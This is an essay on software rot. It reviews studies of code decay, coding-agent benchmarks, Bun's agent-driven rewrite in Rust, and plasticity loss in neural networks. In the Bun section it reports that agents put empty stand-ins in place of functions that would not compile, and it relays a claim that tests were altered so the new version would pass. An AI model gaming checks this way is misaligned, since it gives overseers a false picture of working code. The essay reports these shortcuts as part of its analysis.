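In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, Neamtiu, Xie and Chen tested Lehman's eight laws on 705 official releases of nine open-source programs, with a combined history of 108 years. Only the laws of continuing change and continuing growth held for every program. For each of the other six, either some programs broke the law or the result depended on how the researchers defined it.

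The two laws that survived, that programs in use keep changing and keep growing, have little bearing on rot, and Hanson and Lemire would both accept them. The laws about complexity and quality are more relevant, but they did not hold everywhere, which refutes them as universal laws though not as tendencies. *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2007) suggests that tests of the laws give mixed results because the laws do not account for circumstances such as how modular a program is. *The evolution of the laws of software evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed more than forty years of this work and found that studies still disagreed about whether the laws were valid.

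### What tangled code costs

A researcher can compare a program's tangled parts with its simpler ones instead of asking whether the whole program has aged. In *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, Sturtevant (2013) made this comparison using the product of a successful software company he called Iron Bridge. He followed the product's C++ code through eight releases, as it grew from about 9,900 files to 13,900.

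Sturtevant traced which files relied on which others, directly or through a chain of other files, and sorted them into four groups. Core files rely on many files and have many that rely on them, while peripheral files have few links in either direction. Utility files rely on few files but have many that rely on them. Control files rely on many files but have few that rely on them. He then counted the bug fixes in each group, adjusting for each file's size, age and internal complexity, and for the amount of other work done on it.

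A typical core file had 3.4 times as many bug fixes as a typical peripheral file. For files with simple code, this meant about one fix every 5 releases instead of one every 17. Control files had 2.4 times as many fixes as peripheral files, but utility files had only 48% more. Wimsatt and Schank's theory of entrenchment predicts trouble when many parts depend on the part being changed. Many files depend on utility files, yet these had fewer fixes than control files. But a utility file could have few bugs and still be very hard to redesign.

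Developers also seemed to work more slowly in the core. According to Sturtevant, differences in this kind of complexity could account for a 50% drop in productivity and a tenfold difference in staff turnover. He measured productivity by lines of code, which may understate the productivity of developers in the core if good changes there are short but take a long time to plan. He acknowledged that the best developers may work in the core and get the best offers from other companies, which would explain some of the turnover.

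These comparisons show that tangled code is expensive, but not that code becomes more tangled with age. Sturtevant's counts give some evidence that it does. Core files made up 35% of the total in the first release and 49% in the eighth. The counts of peripheral and control files fluctuate between releases, so the sorting of files into types is probably inexact, but the core's share rose with every release.

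Sturtevant's figures show no visible loss of output as dependencies increased over eight releases, although developers should have slowed down if core files take extra work and their share keeps growing. The average developer in his sample produced 3,357 lines in the first release and 3,676 in the eighth, with no steady trend in between. The share of those lines written to fix bugs fell from 63% to 38%. Other factors, such as experience, may have offset the added dependencies, since developers in the sample had on average been with the company a year longer by the end. Older files also had fewer bugs than younger ones, by about 6% for each year of age, after the same adjustments.

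MacCormack and colleagues followed another commercial program for fifteen years and six major releases. Its tightly coupled files were "harder to kill", meaning more likely to survive into the next version. They were also harder to maintain, because their links to other files kept changing for reasons unrelated to new functions. New files were much more modular than existing ones.

Entrenchment seems to work here as the theory predicts. Parts with many connections stay, and the program grows by adding parts with few connections. But a file may also survive because every version needs what it does. The finding about new files could be good news for the owners, since it suggests that a program with an old, tangled core can keep growing in a modular way.

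MacCormack and colleagues also review earlier work that measured costs more directly. One team examined 65 maintenance projects on 17 systems and found that more complex systems cost more to modify. Another tracked 23 applications for 20 years and found that modifications became smaller and less frequent after owners made more use of standard components. The second result matters more for Hanson's claim because it suggests a program can become easier to maintain late in its life.

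All of these detailed records come from successes, namely the switch, the firm Iron Bridge, and the program MacCormack's team chose. A program that became too tangled to modify would probably have lost its customers, and its change history is unlikely to have reached a researcher. Eick and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of systems that nobody could change anymore. Sturtevant says he could not estimate the cost of uncontrolled complexity, which he notes has caused firms to fail. The records therefore probably understate how bad rot can get, though they show that large programs can remain useful for fifteen years or more.

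### Refactoring and rewriting

Owners of a tangled program can refactor it in steps that keep it working, or rewrite it from scratch. The new program can't completely replace the old one until it does everything that customers still need. A rewrite can correct a bad basic assumption all at once, but the owners may have to pay for both programs for a long time before they get any benefit.

Mozilla is the best-documented case of a large structural repair. Its code came from Netscape, which had developed the browser commercially before opening it to outside programmers. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* maps the dependencies between Mozilla's files before and after a redesign and compares them with those in Linux. The first version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux, but the redesigned version was more modular than both.

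So programmers can remove many accumulated links in one deliberate effort. But one redesign can't test Hanson's view that refactoring becomes less effective each time, and a better map of dependencies doesn't show that later changes cost less. Eick and colleagues found only "suggestive indications" that maintenance intended to tidy up code slows its decay. Sturtevant didn't compare costs before and after a refactoring, but recommended that someone do so. He also warned that when managers can't measure a program's structure, large overhauls often become "death marches" and costly failures, though he gave no failure rate. Despite this risk, Iron Bridge began a programme after the eighth release to split its code into modules with clearly defined connections.

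Fergus Henderson, a Google engineer, writes in *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) that the company rewrites most of its software every few years, and he acknowledges that this takes up a large share of its resources. Hanson is therefore right about the general practice, but his statement that Google rewrites basically all of its software every three years is a little stronger than Henderson's account.

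Henderson gives several reasons for rewriting software, and only some of them concern rot. A rewrite removes complexity that old code has often gathered to meet requirements that no longer matter much. This buildup is close to active rot. He also says that a product's requirements usually change so much within a few years that the old design no longer suits them, which is a change in the environment. His other reasons are that rewriting passes knowledge and a sense of ownership to newer team members, makes it easier for engineers to move between projects, and lets them use modern tools. The benefits to newer members would partly cure Parnas's problem, in which nobody understands the program any more.

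Some arithmetic shows how much rot it would take to justify a three-year cycle on its own. Suppose a rewrite costs C weeks of work, and the yearly cost of maintaining the program rises by g weeks for every year since the last rewrite. If the owners rewrite every T years, then their average yearly cost, apart from a fixed amount, is

C/T + gT/2.

The average work per year is lowest when the owners rewrite the system every T = √(2C/g) years, where C is the work a rewrite takes and g is the amount by which annual maintenance work grows each year. If a rewrite takes 90 weeks, rewriting every three years minimizes work only if annual maintenance grows by 20 weeks each year. If it grows by 5 weeks instead, the owners should wait six years. A company that also gains better-trained staff and a more suitable design from each rewrite would rewrite sooner than this formula suggests, so we can't infer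 how fast Google's code rots from its short rewrite cycle.

A rewrite makes it possible to compare an old program with a new one that does the same job, a comparison that maintenance records almost never contain. While both programs are running, a company could have two similar teams add the same feature, one team to each program, and record the hours. The new program would still have an advantage, because its programmers could learn from the old one what the job required.

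## AI agents that maintain, extend and rewrite code

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read files, edit them, run commands and try again until it marks the task as finished. Agents make it affordable to compare the same change in an old program and a new one, a trial that companies rarely pay two teams to run. Agents could make software rot faster if they tangle code more than people do, but rot could matter less if agents can rebuild old programs cheaply.

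### Agents extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tested 15 language models on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps in total. An agent starts with an empty folder, writes a program to fit a description, and then has to extend it as the requirements grow. In one problem, it writes a tool that searches Python files, then has to extend the tool to search JavaScript and C++, match code by its structure, correct what it finds, and handle three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the first version has to undo them later. The descriptions cover only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests, so it has to choose an architecture without knowing the later requirements.

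Orlanski and colleagues scored the code in two ways. The first, erosion, measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions (named blocks of code) that are already complicated. A function's cyclomatic complexity, CC, is the number of independent paths through it, so each added "if" usually raises it by one. Each function gets a mass,

mass = CC × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose the online shop has ten functions of 16 lines, each with a CC of 3, and a checkout function of 100 lines with a CC of 20. The small functions have a mass of 12 each, or 120 together, and the checkout has 200, so erosion is 200/320, or about 63%. The second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines.

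Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. No agent completed every step of any problem, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of steps. Between the first step and the last, the pass rate on each step's main features fell from about 65% to 36%, while the average cost of a step more than doubled. This looks like active rot, but the later steps may simply be harder. Testing this would require giving an agent a clean program at the last step.

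Verbosity also matches Hanson's account more closely than the other score does, because it counts duplicated code, and a programmer who changes one copy usually has to change the others. A tax rule buried in an enormous function is hard to read, but it is still in one place. Almost all of the rise in verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the wasteful patterns became hardly any more common.

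Orlanski and colleagues then scored 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the projects, and verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects, and agents added it about five times as fast per step. But an agent's step adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while a single edit to a mature project may change only a few lines. Nobody asked human programmers to solve the same 36 problems, either. The difference in the scores themselves is harder to dismiss, since only 18 of the 473 projects were as verbose as the average agent's program.

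Giving three OpenAI models a list of bad habits to avoid reduced average erosion by 34% to 57%. The code still got worse from step to step in most cases, and the list did little to change that trend. Two of the three models also passed all the tests on fewer steps than they had without the list.

### The same task from two starting points

Untidy code matters for Hanson's purposes only if it makes later changes harder. *SWE-CI* (2026), another benchmark, defines maintainability by whether later modifications work. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* by running the same later task from two starting points.

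One study used 100 sequences of three real changes each, drawn from 50 Python projects. Each agent made the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of its own. Across five agent systems and two models, this gave 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code, and the gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because at the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. If the earlier features also had to keep working, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

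Most of this loss came from bugs in the agents' earlier work. In about two thirds of cases, the agent's own starting code already failed a hidden test of an earlier change. Agents ended with everything working in only 1.9% of these cases, and they were also worse at the new task. Where their earlier work had passed, they succeeded about as often from their own code as from the developers' code (57.0% against 54.3%, a difference that could be chance). When an agent succeeded from both starting points, it typically used about 3% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, when starting from its own code.

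These agents often left the program broken, but their correct changes did not make it measurably harder to change later. That counts against fast rot from agents' code but provides little evidence about slow rot, because each program contained at most two earlier changes by the agent, and the developers' versions of the changes had a median length of 17 lines. In the telephone switch, signs of decay took years to build up.

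Pan and colleagues also looked for features of an agent's earlier change that predicted trouble. The number of other parts the change affected did not clearly predict it, but starting from sound agent code seemed to cause a failure in only 36 cases, so they could have missed even a fairly large effect. The clearest pattern was that agents gained more from their own history when the earlier change had touched the functions that the next task needed. This fits Hallowell's idea that recent change makes further change easier.

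### Projects that adopted an agent

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied projects where people and agents work together. It identified 806 open-source projects containing a settings file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used the file's date as the date of adoption. It compared these with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. For each adopter, it estimated the difference between what happened after adoption and what would have happened without it, based on the project's own past and on what happened in other projects during the same months.

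The number of lines the adopters added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 42%, and both remained higher. Unlike in *SlopCodeBench*, code duplication did not rise significantly, perhaps because people were reviewing the work or because the agents were extending existing programs.

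Much of the added complexity came from added code. When He and colleagues allowed for the growth of each program, Cursor's effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. A bigger program is not necessarily more tangled, so the 9% is the better estimate of any damage to structure. Their model suggests that complexity slows later work, but complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel the gain in speed, far more than it did. They think many developers also lost interest in Cursor after the first excitement. The projects adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025, so these results concern tools that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

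### A rewrite in eleven days

The best-documented rewrite by agents is that of Bun, a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner began writing Bun in the programming language Zig in 2021, and in May 2026 he used agents to translate it into Rust. The main account is his own *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), in which he discloses that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used.

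Zig requires programmers to release memory by hand, and Bun's programmers kept forgetting to do so, or doing it twice, which caused leaks and crashes. Rust releases much of the memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes. Bun's memory problems came from the original choice of language, as in the reader's example of C, so they are not active rot.

Sumner spent about three hours with the model working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections. He ran about 50 such workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time, watching for problems and changing the agents' instructions. Eleven days after starting, he merged the translation of 535,496 lines of Zig into the main version of Bun.

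Sumner could check the Rust version because Bun already had a large set of tests written in a language that did not depend on Zig. The tests made more than a million checks on most systems. The agents could also compare each new file with the old one. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The agents sometimes took shortcuts, such as putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile, until Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report, relays a complaint that someone had altered tests so that the new version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests, which leaves open whether anyone altered them.

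The tests missed some faults that the translation had introduced. By July, Sumner knew of 19, all of which the team had fixed. In one, an agent left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. About 4% of the new code was in "unsafe" blocks, where Rust's compiler does not enforce all of its usual memory rules. Prisma, a company that runs Bun in production, found the new code easier to contribute to, but warned that people still had to audit the unsafe parts and review the translation.

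The stable release, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 August, more than three months after the merge. In the complaint *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a long-standing user, lists the release dates that Sumner announced and missed, and counts over 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. The release also contained many new features, so the translation may not have caused the whole delay.

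### Translation and redesign

Sumner kept Bun's architecture. He wanted code that looked as if a machine had converted it line by line, so that anyone who knew the old program would understand the new one. This also made the work much easier, because agents could translate the files separately and the old program determined the right answer for each one. In a redesign, the new parts may not correspond to the old ones, so someone has to decide what each new part will do before an agent can translate anything. Tests can check whether the new design behaves correctly today, but not whether it will be easy to change in five years.

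A faithful translation also preserves the old code's tangled structure. If the online shop's tax rule is spread across five Zig files, it will be spread across five Rust files afterwards. Bun's agents even copied an old off-by-one error into the new code, where it caused crashes.

The port is still a difficulty for Hanson, for two reasons. First, a programming language is about as entrenched as any part of a program can be, since every line depends on it. Sumner says that until very recently the choice was irreversible for a project like his. Second, the agents did some structural repair. The Zig code compiled as a single unit, and Sumner wanted about 100 separate ones, so the agents had to break up circular dependencies between parts. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which they worked through in parallel. The port would count more heavily against Hanson if later changes to Bun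 took less work, but Prisma's favourable impression is only weak evidence that they will. Bun is at least still growing. In *Bun v1.4.3*, Sumner (2026) announced a type checker in October, although it too is a port of an existing program, with a ready-made set of tests.

### Three costs of replacing a program

Anyone replacing a program has to write the new one, find out what the old one did, and move its users across.

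The cost of writing code has clearly fallen, at least for translation. Sumner puts the bill at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year. Gergely notes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the bill is about one engineer's annual salary at a mid-tier American company. By those estimates, the agents cut the cost about threefold, before counting Sumner's own time and the later repairs. They also cut the time about thirtyfold, which mattered because the team hardly had to stop other work and the old program had little time to change while the agents copied it.

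There is less evidence that finding out what an old program does has become easier. The agents worked some of it out from the code by tracing how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. But Bun's creator was supervising them, and his team had spent years writing the tests. Gergely thinks anyone repeating the exercise would need an engineer who knows the program well and a very strong set of tests. An insurer with a forty-year-old claims system might have neither, if the original programmers had retired and nobody had written down which oddities the branch offices relied on. Its situation would be closer to the one Pan and colleagues studied, where agents had no access to the tests that mattered and often broke earlier features without detecting it.

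Bun's users could move to the Rust version easily because it worked the same way for them. Anthropic put it into Claude Code, its coding agent, in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than any on general release. The insurer could also spare its staff from relearning their system by keeping every screen and file format unchanged, but it would then have to keep any flaws in them. If a new design changes how people work, they still need retraining, however quickly an agent wrote it.

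Faster rewriting does not prevent rot, but it reduces the work rot causes, as long as agents don't also speed up the rot. If owners rewrite at the best interval, rewrites and maintenance together take an average of √(2Cg) weeks of work a year, where C is the number of weeks a rewrite takes and g is the number of weeks by which yearly maintenance grows each year. For a 90-week rewrite and maintenance that grows by 5 weeks a year, the average is 30 weeks and the best interval is six years. If agents cut the rewrite to 30 weeks, the average falls to about 17 weeks and the best interval to about three and a half years. But if the agents' maintenance also tripled g, the average would return to 30 weeks.

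## Experiments on neural networks trained on a series of tasks

The trials of coding agents covered only a handful of changes to each program. Researchers can test artificial neural networks on thousands of changes. They can also easily compare an old network with a new one, because creating a new network only requires setting its weights to random numbers.

### How a network learns, and how to measure the loss

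A network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight on that connection and adds up the results. The most popular kind of unit, the ReLU, passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network takes in pixel values, processes them through several layers of units and outputs a guess, such as "cat".

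During training, a program expresses how wrong the guess is as a number called the loss. For each weight it calculates a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little, and then it moves every weight slightly downhill:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 whose slope is 2 becomes 0.48. The program repeats this update many thousands of times, usually making several passes (epochs) through the same examples. This procedure is called gradient descent. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the slopes. In the simplest version of gradient descent, an old network differs from a new one only in its weights, so if it has become worse at learning, the weights must be the cause.

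Some researchers give a network a long series of equally hard tasks and record its score on each after the same amount of training. Others race it against a new network on the same task, or give checkpoints of different ages the same unfamiliar task. To compare checkpoints, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, use the share of the loss that k steps of training remove:

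gain = (loss before − loss after k steps) / loss before.

A network whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 has a gain of 0.5, and so does one whose loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Without the division by starting loss, the second network would look less able to learn only because its loss started lower.

Researchers use "loss of plasticity" for two failures. A network may become unable to fit its new training examples, or it may fit them but do worse on examples it has never seen. Nobody has yet established whether the two have the same cause.

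### Early training that leaves a mark

The second failure can appear even when the task stays the same. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and then on the whole collection. Another network of the same design started from random weights and trained on the whole collection throughout. Both fitted their training images about equally well, but on unseen images the first scored 74.4% and the second 78.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%.

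Training a network on half of the photographs before training it on the full collection made it perform somewhat worse than a network trained from scratch, even when the first stage lasted only a few epochs. The early training should have helped, since both halves came from the same source. Some training settings closed the gap, but the second stage then took about as long as training from scratch, and the final weights bore little resemblance to those learned from the first half.

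The head start barely harmed logistic regression, a simpler model whose loss has a single minimum, so training moves toward the same solution wherever it begins. A deep network's loss has many minima, and early training can determine which one the network reaches. Levinthal's model firms had the same problem, since their form at founding determined which peak they reached.

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) first trained networks on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs. They shrank the photographs from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged them again, which blurred them roughly as a cataract would. After some number of epochs, they switched to the clear photographs and trained for 160 more, the same number used for a comparison network trained only on clear photographs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much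 worse than the comparison network, with up to three times the error.

Networks that began with upside-down photographs or shuffled labels soon recovered, and those that began with pure noise were harmed less than those that began with blurred photographs. Achille and colleagues explain that noise contains no information about photographs, whereas blur leads the network to learn that photographs have no fine detail. So fitting the wrong environment was worse than having no useful experience, as Hanson would expect, but only for some environments.

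The timing fits the idea of software rot less well. Rot should build up as a system ages, but 40 epochs of blurred images did the most harm at around the 30th epoch and little or none later on. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) also reports critical periods in a much simpler type of network, so they don't seem to depend on the complexity of ordinary networks.

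Early experience can also impair later learning in reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. They let one agent collect 100 data points and then updated its network 100,000 times on those alone. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps of normal training.

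No one would train an agent like that in practice, but their next experiment was less extreme. An agent that made nine updates per step instead of the usual one performed poorly. The researchers then gave its stored experience to a new agent of the same design, which rapidly approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had already collected the information it needed but could no longer learn from it.

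### Thousands of tasks

These experiments involve only one or two changes, but Hanson's claim is about systems that keep adapting. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest series of tasks. The researchers drew pairs of categories from 1,000 in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network with 250 passes through 1,200 photographs and then tested it on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

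Networks reached about 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, accuracy had fallen to about 77%, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). A linear network, which has no hidden layers and only computes weighted sums of the pixels, scores about the same. The researchers in effect restarted the linear network for each task, so earlier training could not affect its score. After 2,000 tasks, the deep network had lost nearly all the benefit of its extra layers.

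With smaller step sizes, the scores rose over the first few tasks and then fell. Hallowell's suggestion that recent change makes further change easier was therefore right for those early tasks.

Dohare and colleagues checked how general the decline was with a problem that takes less computation, in which each task scrambles the pixels of the same handwritten digits in a new way. Scores fell whether the scrambling changed often or rarely, and in networks of every size from 100 to 10,000 units per layer, but they fell most in the smallest networks. Hanson expects an architecture to become harder to change as it gets bigger, so this result counts against his view, though the comparison of sizes ran for only 150 tasks.

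Another test is more like maintaining a program, because the network had to keep doing its old job. It began with five categories from CIFAR-100 and received five more at a time until it had all 100. It trained on the old photographs along with the new ones, so forgetting could not explain the result. At each stage, the researchers also trained a new network from scratch on the same categories. The old network did better than the new one up to about 40 categories, then fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. The commenters on Overcoming Bias who argued over whether networks should rot were both partly right, because earlier training helped the network at first but later stopped helping.

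The last test used a simulated robot ant that had to walk forwards while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. PPO, a widely used learning method, did well until the first change and then did worse and worse. When the friction stayed the same, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Researchers typically stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, just before the collapse.

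Hanson makes an exception for stable environments, but the ant's performance collapsed even on a stable floor. The ant's experience was still not stable, because each change in its gait changed the data it learned from. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to the network forgetting a good way of walking and then being unable to learn one again.

Together, these results are better evidence of rot than the maintenance records because they largely rule out the three other explanations for it: stored weights don't wear out, the picture tasks were no harder at the end than at the beginning, and career incentives don't affect a network.

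However, the tasks change very abruptly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) broke each switch into small steps, for instance by mixing in a growing share of examples from the next task, and the networks lost much less plasticity. They also prove that if each step shifts the loss only slightly, gradient descent can track a minimum of the loss from one task to the next. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped around that minimum and that the network starts near it. It therefore gives conditions under which a network can keep up, but doesn't establish when one must fail. Gradual change doesn't always prevent the problem. In one of the small problems that Dohare and colleagues set, only one input flipped at a time, and the error still grew.

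### What goes wrong inside the network

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the main ones tend to appear together.

Some ReLU units stop responding because their total input is negative for every example. Their output is then always zero, and so are the gradients for their incoming weights, so gradient descent no longer changes those weights. In the scrambled-digit problem, up to 25% of units were dead in this way after 800 tasks. A ReLU can also become active for every example. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) points out that such a unit no longer applies a nonlinearity to its input, which leaves the network closer to a linear one.

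The weights also grow, which can shrink the effective learning rate, the size of each step relative to the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, calculate this effect for networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same number. For plain gradient descent, the effective rate is the step size divided by the square of the weights' overall size, so tripling the weights cuts each step's effect to a ninth. For Adam, a popular variant that rescales each step, tripling the weights cuts the effect to a third.

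A network's units can also become too much alike. Researchers measure this by the effective rank of a layer, which is roughly the number of different signals it carries. If pₖ is the share of the layer's total signal strength in direction k, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A layer like that may be adequate for the task the network has just learned, but it gives the network very few distinct features to use in learning the next one.

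The remedies that Dohare and colleagues tried on the scrambled digits help to separate these causes. A penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) stopped the weights from growing and reduced the loss of plasticity, but units kept dying, the rank kept falling and some of the loss remained. Growing weights are therefore probably one cause among several. Another remedy, shrink-and-perturb, almost stopped the decline even though the network's rank ended up lower than in ordinary training, so a low rank can't be enough to cause the decline. Dropout, which switches units off at random during training, made the decline worse although all three measures looked much the same as in ordinary training, so something else must have made it worse.

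Wang and colleagues have since proved that a high rank does not guarantee plasticity. They construct a network whose representation of n inputs has an effective rank of n − 2, close to the maximum, and a task that needs exactly one of the missing directions. Gradient descent makes no progress on that task at any step size, while a wide enough random network will, with high probability, learn nearly all of it in a single step. The example is deliberately artificial, but it shows that a network can be ready to learn most tasks and still be unable to learn a particular one. A single adaptability score that ignores the next task could therefore be misleading. Parter and colleagues' circuits similarly adapted quickly only when the new goal resembled the old ones.

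There is still no agreed explanation for the loss of plasticity. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, reviewed the proposed mechanisms and concluded that many could not account for it. *NeuMoSync* (2026) still lists several mechanisms: dormant units, saturated units (ones stuck at an extreme value) and a loss of curvature, which leaves fewer directions in which training can make progress.

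### Keeping a network plastic

All the same, several remedies work without a full explanation, mostly by restoring something that a new network has.

Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues devised, replaces a few units at a time. After each training step, the program updates a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights).

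The program periodically picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disrupt what the network already does. New units are exempt for a while, because they would otherwise have the lowest scores and be replaced immediately. In the CIFAR-100 test, the program replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates.

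This eliminated the loss in the CIFAR-100 test, and in the ImageNet series the network stayed plastic for 5,000 tasks. On the last task, it needed about 10 epochs to reach its best accuracy, while a new network needed about 125. The method adds little computation, but it does nothing to prevent forgetting. The score reflects only the current data, so the program may discard a unit that an earlier task relied on.

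Nikishin and colleagues used a cruder method, periodic resets. At regular intervals, they gave new random weights to the last layers of an agent's network, or sometimes to the whole network, but kept the agent's stored experience. Performance dropped after each reset and usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Resets raised the average of the middle half of scores by between 26% and 34% for three learning methods. The agent did much worse if the researchers emptied its memory too, so the method doesn't suit an agent that stores nothing, which would have to start again from the beginning.

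Ash and Adams proposed shrink-and-perturb, in which the program multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise before training on new data. When they fed a network CIFAR-10 photographs in batches of 1,000 and multiplied its weights by 0.6 each time, it matched the accuracy of networks trained from scratch in much less time. Stronger shrinking tended to improve accuracy but lengthened training. The settings matter a lot, and Dohare and colleagues found that bad ones made the loss of plasticity worse.

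Kumar and colleagues pull the weights back towards their starting values. They add a penalty to the loss,

total = loss + λ × (sum of squared distances from the starting weights),

so that any weight the current task doesn't need drifts back to where it began. On five series of image tasks, this preserved plasticity more consistently than the other methods they tried. The program has to keep a copy of the starting weights, and the drift presumably erases some knowledge that only earlier tasks used. Pulling the weights towards zero can also be too restrictive. The ant needed such a strong penalty of that kind that it never found the better ways of walking.

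Lyle and colleagues rescale the weights to their original size after each update and occasionally raise, or "rewarm", the learning rate, either on a schedule or when a change in the loss suggests that the task has changed. A high learning rate lets the network overwrite what it learned early on, but it also prevents fine adjustments, so the rate has to come down again. A program that keeps rewarming therefore spends much of its time relearning details.

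*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested remedies on agents that learn from their own latest behaviour, as the ant did. Several remedies that had worked in other settings failed, and some did worse than no treatment. A group of "regenerative" methods helped consistently.

### How far the remedies answer Hanson

Under standard training, networks of many designs lose plasticity much as Hanson describes, becoming slower to adapt than they once were and slower than new networks. But his stronger claim, that no affordable design avoids rot, does not hold in these experiments. After thousands of tasks, networks trained with continual backpropagation, a minor addition to standard training, were still learning well.

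Hanson could fairly reply that periodic resets replace a network rather than readapt it. An agent that gets an entirely new network every 200,000 steps throws the old one away and keeps the records, much as a company might rewrite a program from its tests. But this objection doesn't apply to continual backpropagation, which leaves most of the network in place.

Hanson has a better reply, which is that the networks were allowed to forget. In the ImageNet series, old tasks almost never came back, so a network could lose its knowledge of cats and houses without hurting its results. The online shop must still charge domestic tax correctly after it starts to sell abroad. The CIFAR-100 test did require the network to keep its old abilities, and continual backpropagation passed it, which makes this the most troublesome result for Hanson. But the network could keep training on every old photograph,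 while the owner of a forty-year-old program may have no comparable record of what it is supposed to do.

Continual backpropagation also avoids the parts that are hardest to change in software. It replaces the units on which the rest of the network depends least, which in Wimsatt and Schank's terms are the least entrenched, and so maintains a supply of spare units for new tasks. A programmer with tangled checkout code, by contrast, has to change code that five other files rely on.

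Hanson also exempts small and simple systems, and these networks are small by current standards. Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic study of large language models was impossible because a single training run would cost millions of dollars. They expected their method to add little in ordinary fine-tuning, which involves only a few new tasks.

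## Language models: whether longer training makes them harder to change

Researchers have found cheaper ways to test large language models than the systematic study that Dohare and colleagues ruled out. Some developers publish checkpoints from the middle of a pretraining run, so anyone can fine-tune an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same model and compare the results. Researchers can also train many small models and look for a trend that might extend to large ones.

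### Ossification

An early warning came from *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), for which OpenAI researchers trained models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, while others had already been pretrained on ordinary English text. Each model then trained on Python until it stopped improving.

With little Python to train on, the pretrained models did much better than models trained from scratch. But with more than about 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models, which had about a million parameters (adjustable weights), did better when trained from scratch. Small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size needs to come within about 1% of its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification" and compared it to the bad habits people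 can pick up if they don't train for a sport from a young age.

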